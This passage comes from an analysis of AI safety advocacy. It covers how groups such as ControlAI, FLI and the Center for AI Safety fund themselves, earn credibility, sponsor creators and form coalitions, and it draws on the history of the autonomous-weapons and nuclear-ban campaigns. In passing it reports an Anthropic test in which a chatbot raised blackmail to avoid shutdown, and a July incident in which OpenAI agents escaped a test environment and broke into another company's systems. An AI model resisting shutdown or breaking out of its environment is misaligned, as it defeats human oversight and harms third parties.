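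The immediate reason the Center closed was that it ran out of money. In 2025, a former staff member admitted that nobody really knew how much the work had achieved, and offered several explanations for the closure, including the Center's own mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The former staffer had expected to blame the funders, but gave these mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funding world.

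The funders' caution still mattered. Some feared that clumsy lobbying would turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, so they set a very high standard for the groups they would support. They also found research easier to judge. The former staffer guessed that about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year went to lobbying and similar work, though the true share could be several times higher or lower. García Martínez quotes another estimate, that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. She cares less about the exact ratio but agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money.

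American tax law makes this worse. A group that mainly lobbies usually registers as a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations and workplace giving schemes can't fund such groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, supported the Center several times, but too few others did.

The former staffer concluded that Washington needed a successor willing to talk openly about catastrophe and an organization to train advocates, since fellowships were training hundreds of researchers but none existed for would-be lobbyists. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither would fix the money problem. ControlAI may have handled that problem better by counting the lawmakers who signed its statement, which gave funders a list they could check. The Center would have told funders about its relationships, which might have been more useful in a crisis but were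 impossible to verify. The danger for ControlAI is that staff who are told to raise the count will look for the easiest signatures. Miotti and colleagues reduce that risk by counting only statements about extinction or superintelligence, but they don't eliminate it, since a backbench peer counts as much as a former minister.

### Few donors or many

Like the Center, ControlAI depends on large gifts. It asks individuals to get in touch if they are considering giving $100,000 or more, and isn't set up to accept small donations. This saves time, as one large donor needs less administration than ten thousand small ones, but it excludes supporters who would happily give $10 a month.

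A group could easily overestimate how much its subscribers would give. If 2 per cent of 200,000 subscribers, roughly the size of ControlAI's list by May 2026, gave $10 a month, the group would raise $480,000 a year. Even 2 per cent is probably too optimistic, because sending an email is free. The money would pay for a handful of lobbyists, who could carry on if a major donor left, but it would be far less than the $50 million a year that Miotti and colleagues want. They estimate that their budget would give about a 10 per cent chance of winning an international ban, rising to 30 per cent with $500 million. They say these figures come mostly from "gut feeling", so a donor should judge the plan by what it would pay for, which includes about 18 people to brief members of Congress and $16 million of advertising worldwide.

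The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows what a group can do with a very large gift, which in its case came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its Protect What's Human advertising campaign gives it complete control over the wording, which no coalition partner would give it. FLI doesn't need anyone's approval for an advertisement and can change or withdraw one overnight.

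Advertising on this scale can reach a lot of people. Miotti and colleagues estimate that YouTube advertisements cost about $9 per thousand views, within a range of $3 to $23. At the average price, FLI's maximum budget of $8 million would buy nearly 900 million views. If the five states it is concentrating on had 40 million adults in total, each adult could see the advertisements about 22 times, more than the seven to ten that Miotti and colleagues think people need before they remember a message. Production costs and television prices would reduce that number, but the campaign would still be large enough for people to notice.

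People can remember an advertisement's message without acting on it. An advertisement can't follow up with a senator's office, and viewers know who paid for it. When the money runs out, FLI keeps only the supporters whose contact details it collected. A group that controls its own message may also choose not to use it for its most difficult demand. The name Protect What's Human would suit a campaign about chatbots for children as well as one about superintelligence, which may be why FLI chose it.

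### Warning signs

Dependence on one funder is the easiest problem to see. A founder should know how many months the group could pay its staff if its largest donor left. If the answer is less than six, finding a second donor is more urgent than hiring another lobbyist. A group with one funder will also find it hard to keep a demand that the funder has stopped believing in, because the staff will notice the change even if nobody tells them to drop the demand.

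Supporters who never act are harder to spot, because a long mailing list can look impressive even if few people on it do anything. ControlAI publishes how many people have written to a lawmaker and how many give time every week, and other groups should do the same. A founder should worry if the list doubles but the number of active people doesn't grow. The same test applies to lawmakers. A parliamentarian who signed a statement in 2025 but hasn't spoken, voted or written on the issue since is not an active supporter, and staff who only count signatures may not notice.

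New groups can also duplicate the work of existing ones. The Center's former staffer argued that advocates don't compete much for lawmakers' attention, and Foster's continued interest after the demonstration day is a small piece of evidence for that. They do compete for donors. A British group founded in late 2026 to brief backbenchers about extinction would be approaching many MPs whom ControlAI has already met. Ministers and senior civil servants have heard far less from campaigners, so a founder with experience in Whitehall might do more good by briefing them, or might apply to work at ControlAI instead.

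## Earning credibility

A minister who agrees to meet a new group will want to know whom it speaks for and who pays its staff. An established NGO can point to its members and to decades of published accounts. A group founded in 2023 has to offer other evidence, and what convinces the minister may not convince a union member, a reporter or an AI researcher.

### Who has to believe the group

Lawmakers look for expertise and for constituents. A teachers' union has members who vote, but it probably has nobody on staff who has worked inside an AI company. Dedicated organizations can supply that expertise by hiring people who have. Jeffrey Ladish, for example, was a security engineer at Anthropic before he launched Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. By April 2026 he had appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders, according to The Philadelphia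 Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

An insider's background can also raise doubts about their independence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. An established NGO that takes no money from the industry avoids that suspicion.

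*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on AI and found that over half of those writing to US regulators cited their own work. Most of these self-citations came from 38 organizations of nearly every type. A dedicated group that sends a regulator its own research won't stand out, so it should also cite people who have no connection with it. The study also borrows a distinction between experts who widen the range of policy options and experts who narrow it. A group founded to win a ban narrows the range by design, so an official who wants a neutral list of options will probably ask a university.

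An NGO's own members are more likely to listen to it. In *Public opinion towards interest groups*, Rasmussen and Reher (2024) asked 9,357 people in Germany, Britain and the United States whether parliamentary hearings should involve various groups. The answers depended on people's ties to the groups, and ties to groups campaigning for a cause mattered more than ties to business. The study did not ask about AI, and members of a bird charity, for example, might reasonably question how much it knows about the subject.

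Reporters can check a group's past claims. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told fellow creators that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder" because of a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. A reporter who reads the paper and decides that the title oversold it may be slower to believe the next warning.

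AI researchers are the hardest to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short texts about AI safety. Their favourite was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, but the readings didn't clearly change their opinions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment after the event, and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate and 20 per cent lowered it, though with only 89 people surveyed, that may be just a handful. People who choose to attend such an event also aren't typical.

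### Experiments with messengers

No published experiment appears to have compared an established NGO with a dedicated organization as messengers on frontier AI. Zhang (2026) came fairly close in the dataset *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. In April 2026, Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults a social media post about an AI risk and varied its source. The sources included scientists, governments and AI companies, but no NGO. Advocates therefore have to rely on experiments about other policies, which mostly suggest that a message's source matters less than advocates might hope.

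*How interest groups influence public opinion* (Dür 2018) tested arguments about a proposed trade agreement on 6,826 people in France, Germany and Britain. Among people shown no argument, 40 per cent supported the agreement. A specific argument against it, about protection for foreign investors, cut support to 19 per cent, and a specific argument in favour raised it to 46 per cent. Attributing the same argument to Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or a business association made no statistically significant difference, however much people trusted the NGOs. In a second experiment, with 4,001 people in Germany and Spain, Dür told participants only which side an organization took on the Paris climate agreement, and the organization's name again had little effect in most cases.

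Later studies had similar results. *Can interest groups shape public opinion?* (Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues, 2026) tested messages supporting climate policies on 9,000 people in Germany and Britain, and found them about equally persuasive whether they came from Greenpeace, a broad coalition or no named source. *A Source Like Any Other?* (Jungherr, Wuttke and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing an advocate's choice between an established group and a new one. It compared versions of a message about an environmental policy attributed to a well-known group, a little-known one or no group, and none of the versions had a significant effect.

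Politicians may care more about the source. For *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz surveyed about 300 elected Chilean politicians in 2022 and asked how credible a politician like themselves would find six sources, on a scale of one to seven. An academic scored 5.9 and a government agency 5.2. Oceana, a well-known environmental NGO, scored 4.4, while a housing association that Cruz had invented scored 5.0. This is somewhat encouraging for founders, since politicians can't hold a grudge against a group they have never heard of. But left-wing politicians rated the invented group higher than other politicians did, so a new organization shouldn't count on being received equally well by everyone.

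Cruz then gave the politicians short policy briefs and varied who criticized the policy. They rated a housing policy 5.5 out of ten when the criticism came from an academic and 5.4 when it came from the invented association. They rated a nuclear power policy 3.8 when the criticism came from the government agency and 4.3 when the same words came from Oceana. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a real effect of half a point could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

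In all these experiments, the researchers showed people the message, whereas a campaign has to reach them first. A newspaper is more likely to print a letter from Greenpeace than one from a group its editor has never heard of, and an experiment in which everybody reads the letter can't measure that advantage. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that broad coalitions tend to do better with policymakers in observational studies, even though they don't persuade the public more than a single group does. An established partner therefore probably helps more by providing access and showing broad support than by changing minds. A new group can make up some of the difference with precise arguments. In Dür's experiment, for example, the weak argument for the trade deal was that it would help the economy, and the strong one was that it would create 150,000 jobs.

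Cruz suggests that a source could also have more influence when it surprises people by arguing against its apparent interest, as a business lobby would by backing higher taxes on its own sector. AI company employees who ask for a slowdown fit that description, but nobody seems to have tested whether they are more persuasive than a union or a charity.

### Whom people trust

NGOs generally rank below academics and above business. In the three countries Dür studied, people trusted Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth more than business associations, and Chilean politicians gave the bankers' association only 3.6. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops, the top three choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. The companies developing AI ranked fourth.

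That seems to favour dedicated groups, which rely heavily on scientists' signatures. But Americans have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI scientists' work causes unintended consequences, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which used panel data from 2023 to 2025. A computer scientist who warns about AI may therefore be trusted less than campaigners expect, and having a doctor or biologist make the case as well could help.

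### Wealthy donors

Opponents of dedicated organizations often say that a few rich people have paid for the public's fear of AI. David Sacks, a former White House AI and crypto czar who has since launched a political committee on AI, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. Wang (2026) made a more detailed version of this argument in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in October in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Wang accuses the effective altruism movement of using that summer's AI incidents to gain influence.

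Much of Wang's case concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode supported the letter. Wang reports that one of Guidelight's leaders spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a philanthropic organization that had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Wang also reviews Encode's published list of funders. This shows that the organizers share donors and past employers, but not that the donors dictated the employees' opinions or that anyone invented the incident in July when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

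The claim about concentrated money is largely true. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes the field as an elite-led project with close ties to major donors, and cites critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Opponents use these ties to argue that safety rules would favour Anthropic. Kokotajlo denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. A group that asks for a ban on superintelligence can add that it wants to stop Anthropic too, but this is harder to say for a group that asks only for licensing.

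The industry's side has far more money for politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with over $100 million. But FLI still depends on large gifts. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, blames the money on both sides for polarizing the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while civil rights get too little attention. Her organization endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so she is not simply siding with the industry.

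A union or consumer federation that depends on members' subscriptions doesn't have this problem until it accepts a grant to work on AI. If FLI or one of its donors pays for a policy officer inside a union, critics can say that the union's concern about AI was bought too. The union can answer them more easily if its members voted for the policy before it accepted the grant.

### Paid creators

Advocates also pay people who already have audiences online. ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that all the videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. FLI had funded 30 projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that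 60 per cent of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society.

Andrea Miotti defends ControlAI's sponsorship by saying that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get much of their information from creators. That explains why the group pays, but it doesn't answer the objection that viewers may mistake a sponsor's opinion for the presenter's. Hank Green of SciShow gave a better answer. He wants his viewers to hear a range of views on AI, and he has also interviewed critics of the companies' hype without any sponsor. He leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the sponsorship evidently didn't buy his agreement. A sceptic could reply that ControlAI paid for nearly two million views of a message the presenter himself doubts.

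These videos probably did not create the alarm that pollsters found in the autumn of 2026. ControlAI's two biggest had 3.4 million views worldwide between them, whereas 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Paid videos can still influence which remedy people have heard of, which is a good reason to tell viewers who paid and whether the sponsor approved the script.

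### Team Human

The Center for AI Safety has since tried to benefit from people's trust in creators on a much larger scale. In October 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, including Mark Rober, who makes science videos and has 83 million. The number of individuals is smaller, because many people subscribe to several of these channels. Some of the channels make gaming and family videos, so a good share of subscribers are probably too young to vote.

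The experiments on messengers suggest that a favourite creator's name may add little to an argument people would have read anyway. But most subscribers to a gaming channel would never have opened the Center's newsletter, so the creators mainly supply an audience. The Center also asks for each signer's postcode so that it can send the signature to the right representative. This lets it show lawmakers support from their own constituents, which a group without members usually lacks.

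Creators bring their own reasons, as established NGOs do. Jenny Hoyos signed to fight misinformation made with AI, and Lindsay Nikole signed "to protect the environment". The maker of Joseph's Machines, whose reason was closest to the Center's own concerns, cited the July escape. All of them signed the same short statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements, so the Center can fairly say that they support that. It would have less basis for telling a minister that they also endorse the plan further down the page, which includes tracking AI chips and setting up an international watchdog. The creators also risk their reputations, and one who has to explain chip controls to annoyed fans may not help again.

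### The radical flank

A group's reputation also depends on people it doesn't control. The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's more confrontational groups do to its moderate ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that such groups can raise a subject's profile so that "all boats rise", but that violence can tarnish a whole movement.

Her example of the helpful kind is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that it had failed. Social Change Lab nevertheless concluded from its research that the protests massively raised the profile of insulation, which helped more moderate groups win real changes in policy. But gas prices were also soaring when the protests began in autumn 2021, and would probably have drawn attention to insulation anyway. Unlike a ban on superintelligence,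 the remedy the moderate groups had ready was also cheap and uncontroversial.

Some AI protesters have used confrontational but legal tactics. In 2025 a few went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought one-day protests were too easy to ignore. An established NGO might find these hunger strikes embarrassing but could hardly call them dangerous.

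In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. Reports described the person as a senior member of Stop AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. In the spring of 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The connection was close enough for Lehane to use against people who had nothing to do with the crime, although a book's authors aren't responsible for an attack just because the attacker read it.

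No established partner appears to have publicly withdrawn after either incident. The teachers' and actors' unions endorsed the declaration alongside PauseAI about four months after the OpenAI lockdown. In September 2026, well after the attack on Altman's home, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* still carried the logos of PauseAI, ControlAI and FLI beside those of unions and Christian groups. Ekō also kept its petition for the declaration open and added a link to a news article from July. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't account for organizations that quietly decided not to join. Leaving a name on a website is also easier than appearing with PauseAI at a press conference the morning after an attack.

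### Practices an outsider can check

An established NGO's board will want evidence before it lends its name to a newer group. The easiest evidence to look for is a list of donors and amounts, which shows how much of the budget comes from the largest donor. Publishing the list gives opponents material to use against the group, as Encode found when Wang went through its funders, but the same names are much more damaging when a reporter uncovers them.

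A conflict policy should cover investments as well as salaries. The board can ask whether any major donor, trustee or senior employee holds shares in an AI company, and who would replace that person in decisions that could affect the company's value. A group that pays creators should also list their names, the amounts paid and any right it had to approve what they said.

Corrections are a good test of a group's credibility because every busy campaign makes mistakes, like the mix-up over which AFL-CIO body had signed FLI's declaration. If a group posts dated corrections on its website, partners can see how quickly it admits errors and whether it repeats the same kind of mistake. A group that has campaigned for three years without correcting anything probably isn't checking for errors.

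Nearly every group condemns violence after an incident, as Stop AI did, so a condemnation alone doesn't show that an organization is careful. A written rule that already applied to members and volunteers is better evidence, particularly if it specifies who can expel someone and when the group will call the police. PauseAI bans all illegal activity, which is stricter than banning violence, and it loses supporters who believe in peaceful civil disobedience as a result. The ban also gives a nervous charity a clear rule to show its trustees.

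## Running a joint campaign of new and established groups

After a charity's trustees agree to work with a newer group, the charity still has to settle who will run the joint campaign. In most joint campaigns, a steering committee of a few member organizations decides strategy, and a secretariat of staff carries it out. The members also need one demand they all support, and rules about who may join and who may speak for the campaign.

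### Committees, staff and rules

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has all of these. According to its *About Us* page, it has more than 300 member organizations in over 75 countries, and twelve of them sit on the steering committee, its main decision-making body. At most 4 per cent of the members therefore decide what the campaign asks for. This is hard to avoid, because 300 organizations would struggle to agree on a press release during a week of negotiations, but a group without a seat on the committee should expect little say. Written terms of reference, which the campaign sends out only on request, cover how it chooses the committee, how the committee makes decisions and what committee members must contribute. An NGO asked to join an AI campaign should read the equivalent document first.

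A famous member also brings less than its size suggests. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that only a few of a big NGO's professionals take part in a campaign like this. Amnesty International, which is on the committee, has a following of more than seven million people, but its arms control and technology teams and its national sections do the work. An AI campaign that recruited Amnesty would likewise get its name and a few specialists' time, and would have to ask separately for Amnesty to email its followers.

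Who controls the message depends largely on who wrote the demand and who employs the staff. Roughly, the arrangements in use work like this:

| Arrangement | Who controls the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A founder writes a text and others sign it | The founder, until partners rewrite it for their own members | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| One large NGO supplies the coordinator | The steering committee on paper, and largely the big NGO in practice | Stop Killer Robots, 2012–2021 |
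| The campaign employs its own staff | The steering committee, with staff choosing the daily wording | Stop Killer Robots now |
| Members share projects but no single demand | Each member on policy, and the coalition's executives on its general aims | Pro-Human AI Coalition |

The rule about joining matters most when members disagree about the demand. In October 1998 eight NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and Oxfam, founded a network on small arms. Amnesty wanted to talk about human rights, Oxfam about development and others about preventing conflict, but they could work together despite those differences. However, Amnesty and Oxfam wanted a treaty to regulate arms transfers, while Human Rights Watch feared the political consequences of opposing the American gun lobby. In 2003 Amnesty and Oxfam set up a separate coalition, without Human Rights Watch, to campaign for a treaty, and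 states adopted one ten years later.

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer 2020) describes a rule that could prevent such a split. In the negotiations that produced the landmine treaty, only states that openly supported a ban had full voting rights, and the others could watch. A campaign against superintelligence could apply the same rule to its members. A consumer federation that wanted only safety tests could attend meetings and receive briefings, but couldn't vote on whether to drop the demand for a ban. However, large NGOs are used to having a vote and may not join without one.

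Members can usually speak for themselves as long as only the secretariat speaks for the campaign. It helps to agree on this early, because reporters will call whichever member they know best, and that could be the member least willing to keep to the agreed wording.

### From four academics to 300 organizations

In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who had never campaigned before, began asking states to negotiate a code of conduct on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to press for regulation. They asked the big disarmament organizations for support, but Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) declined. As late as spring 2011, no NGO had formally put the subject on its agenda.

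In March 2008 Richard Moyes expressed interest in a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, but he found little support at the NGO where he worked. In 2011 he founded Article 36 with another experienced campaigner, Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the campaign against cluster munitions. Nash told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that no existing organization would have let him and Moyes work on whichever weapon needed attention. On 5 March 2012 Article 36 became the first NGO to publicly call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

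Human Rights Watch then began working seriously on the issue. On 17 November 2012, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form a coalition, although the campaign dates its formation to October. Two days after the meeting, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing that autonomous weapons couldn't comply with the laws of war because those laws require human judgement.

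ICRAC was not one of the seven. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch recalled that her colleagues first talked to NGOs they had worked with on cluster munitions, and only eventually invited Sharkey. By then the founders had agreed to seek a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, but ICRAC had asked for regulation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think this disagreement was partly a contest for control. Arguing over the details of regulation would have required the technical knowledge that ICRAC's members had, whereas a humanitarian case for a ban suited organizations that had won bans on landmines and cluster munitions. ICRAC got one of the eight seats on the first steering committee, but the other seven organizations or their leaders had worked closely on the landmine campaign.

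The campaign launched publicly on 23 April 2013, when a friendly, human-shaped robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square in London. That November, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty restricting particular weapons, agreed to hold talks on the subject, and the talks began in 2014. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organizations in 66 countries, and it has since passed 300. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021. The campaign now has its own executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, who spent more than a decade at the ICRC.

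### What the specialists contributed

Rosert and Sauer come close to saying that the specialists achieved little until a gatekeeper took up the issue. In their account, ICRAC raised awareness among academics and other experts between 2010 and 2013, but the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch adopted it. The dates are consistent with this account, since Sharkey spent five years asking for rules without getting formal talks, and the coalition got them within a year of its founding meeting.

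The dates don't explain why Human Rights Watch acted. Sharkey and his colleagues may have made its decision possible by turning a remote worry into a subject that serious people discussed. The campaign also needed people who could explain robotics to diplomats, and it gave ICRAC a seat that it still holds. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's history doesn't describe ICRAC persuading Human Rights Watch. They credit Article 36 instead, and Moyes's interest began before ICRAC existed, though after Sharkey's first public appeals.

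Most likely, the academics raised the subject, two well-connected campaigners sped up the effort, and Human Rights Watch brought it to governments.

Campaigning on frontier AI has already departed from this sequence in one respect. Lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence although no large human rights or humanitarian NGO had publicly adopted the demand, and ControlAI wrote the British bill. Evidently a dedicated organization doesn't need a gatekeeper to get a bill introduced. It may still need one for a treaty, because disarmament diplomats have worked with Human Rights Watch for decades and most have probably never met anyone from ControlAI.

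ICRAC's experience also suggests that a dedicated group may lose control of its demand when a much larger partner joins. ICRAC got the international campaign it wanted, but the campaign called for a ban instead of regulation. Attending the New York meeting might not have changed that, since ICRAC's members would have faced seven organizations that had mostly worked together before. But they could at least have argued for regulation before the others agreed on a ban.

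### Where the treaty talks stand

After more than a decade of meetings, states have not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate for negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 member states decide by consensus, which allowed the United States, Russia and other military powers to block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

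Instead, states told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots said the weaker mandate would delay prohibitions. The ambassador is partly right, because governments will find it harder to talk in generalities once they have a draft to discuss. But if the same consensus rule applies to the final decision, the countries that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

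The campaign has done better at winning over other governments. In 2020, 30 states backed its call for a ban. During the 2026 conference, the campaign published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 more cautiously, as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Support has clearly grown, though it may not have tripled. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its members, which would be a comfortable majority if the convention allowed a vote.

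### Copying the landmine campaign

Rosert and Sauer predicted in 2020 that the campaign's strategy would probably fail because it copied earlier bans too closely. They compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, which states banned within the CCW in 1995, and landmines, which states banned outside it in 1997. Those weapons caused distinctive injuries that anyone could picture, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and use for some tasks but not others. An autonomous drone may look just like one with a human pilot. Campaigners therefore struggle to say which weapons are the bad ones. The name "killer robots" attracts reporters but also helps opponents dismiss the subject as science fiction.

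The campaign's main legal argument, that machines couldn't tell civilians from soldiers, was also vulnerable because engineers might one day build machines that could. Rosert and Sauer suggested arguing instead that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also wanted the campaign to ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on a type of weapon, and to press the CCW to decide by majority vote.

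The campaign has since moved towards the first two of these changes, though perhaps not because of their criticism. It now talks about dignity and "meaningful human control", and wants a treaty that would both prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, which is closer to what ICRAC requested in 2009. It has also widened its aims to include policing, border control and the inequalities that technology makes worse. These may appeal more to Privacy International, one of the newer members of its steering committee, than to disarmament diplomats. It is hard to see how the advice on voting could have worked, since the states that benefit from the consensus rule would presumably have to give it up.

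The argument about accuracy is also relevant to people who warn about superintelligence. If they campaign on the claim that companies can't control their models, their case will weaken if a company appears to learn how. They could instead argue that no company has the right to decide for everybody whether to build superintelligence. That argument doesn't depend on the state of the technology, though it may frighten people less.

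The campaign's best defence is that talks often fail in one forum before succeeding in another. A CCW review conference in 1995 and 1996 produced only weak restrictions on landmines. Canada then started separate negotiations in which a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, and countries signed a ban in Ottawa 14 months later. A similar process led to a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. On this view, diplomats have learned the subject during the years in Geneva, and the campaign now knows which governments might join talks elsewhere.

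This is plausible, but supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could have moved the talks out of Geneva at any time since 2014 and haven't. If they did, Russia and the United States would probably stay away. A treaty could still be useful without them. Rosert and Sauer credit the landmine treaty with almost ending the use, production and trade of landmines, partly because it put pressure on countries that never joined. But that effect can fade when countries feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty out of fear of Russia.

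### The nuclear campaign

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, an established federation of doctors' organizations, proposed the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2006. ICAN launched in April 2007 with its own coordinator, Felicity Hill, who had experience in nuclear disarmament. At first its message was much like that of older peace campaigns, and activists at an early rally in Melbourne used slogans such as "Peace Not War."

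That changed from 2010, as the cluster munitions campaign wound down and its veterans began to join. They collected evidence about radiation and testimony from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and talked more about human suffering than deterrence. In early 2012 ICAN appointed a new director and formed a new steering committee that included Article 36 and Norwegian People's Aid. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen mapped the links between the members' websites and found that the newcomers were more central than the physicians who had started the campaign.

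Giving ICAN its own staff therefore didn't keep the physicians who founded it in charge of the message. They had less to regret than ICRAC, though, because the newcomers changed the argument but kept the goal. In 2017 a group of states without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty prohibiting them, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize. No nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would have the same gap, and there would be less time to close it.

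### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

A broad coalition on AI, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, already exists, having launched on 15 September 2026. Despite its name, it is separate from the groups that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Project Liberty's launch announcement, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), describes members from "technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy, and movement-building". That list doesn't mention the unions, churches and parents' groups that gave the declaration its breadth.

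Two of the Pro-Human AI Coalition's five co-founders, Tomicah Tillemann and Lara Galinsky, are executives of the coalition. The others are Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. Their organizations hold three of the five seats on the steering committee, and the Omidyar Network and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, hold the other two. None of the five is a mass-membership group. FLI and the Omidyar Network both make grants, so a small member that disagreed with the committee might be disagreeing with a possible funder.

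The coalition's published aims don't include a limit on superintelligence. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and complains that a handful of corporations are deciding how AI works, who owns people's data and who profits. It divides its work into five streams:

- coordinating policy at state, federal and international level
- designing a "pro-human AI stack", meaning the architecture for AI systems that are safe, open and fair
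- helping countries other than the United States and China to work together
- developing campaigns with messages that move people "from concern to action"
- creating market demand and incentives for better AI.

An advocate of a ban could make good use of the work on policy, messages and smaller powers, the last of which might help a British government that wants an international agreement. Building AI systems and stimulating demand for them would fit less well with a call to pause frontier development, although a member could consistently do both while opposing superintelligence.

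The broader aims may have made it easier to recruit cautious organizations. Neither the Omidyar Network nor Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed FLI's declaration as an organization by May 2026, but both have joined the coalition. This would make sense if some groups are happy to be publicly associated with FLI as long as they don't have to ask for a ban, though these are only two cases and both groups may have had other reasons.

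The Pro-Human AI Coalition has no specific shared demand, so it is closer to an alliance than a joint campaign. FLI could use its seat to propose a ban on superintelligence, but some members might leave as a result. FLI could more easily use the coalition to meet potential partners, then set up a separate campaign with those that accept the ban, much as Amnesty and Oxfam did on small arms.

### Where the weapons comparison fails

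A campaign against superintelligence can copy these committees more safely than it can copy the strategy. Governments buy weapons and decide how to use them, so a treaty between governments reaches most of the people whose behaviour it is meant to change. The United States helped clear the way for a ban on blinding lasers by deciding that its own forces wouldn't use them. But private companies build frontier AI, so a government that signed a treaty would still have to pass laws against some of its own most valuable businesses, whose investors can pay for a lot of lobbying.

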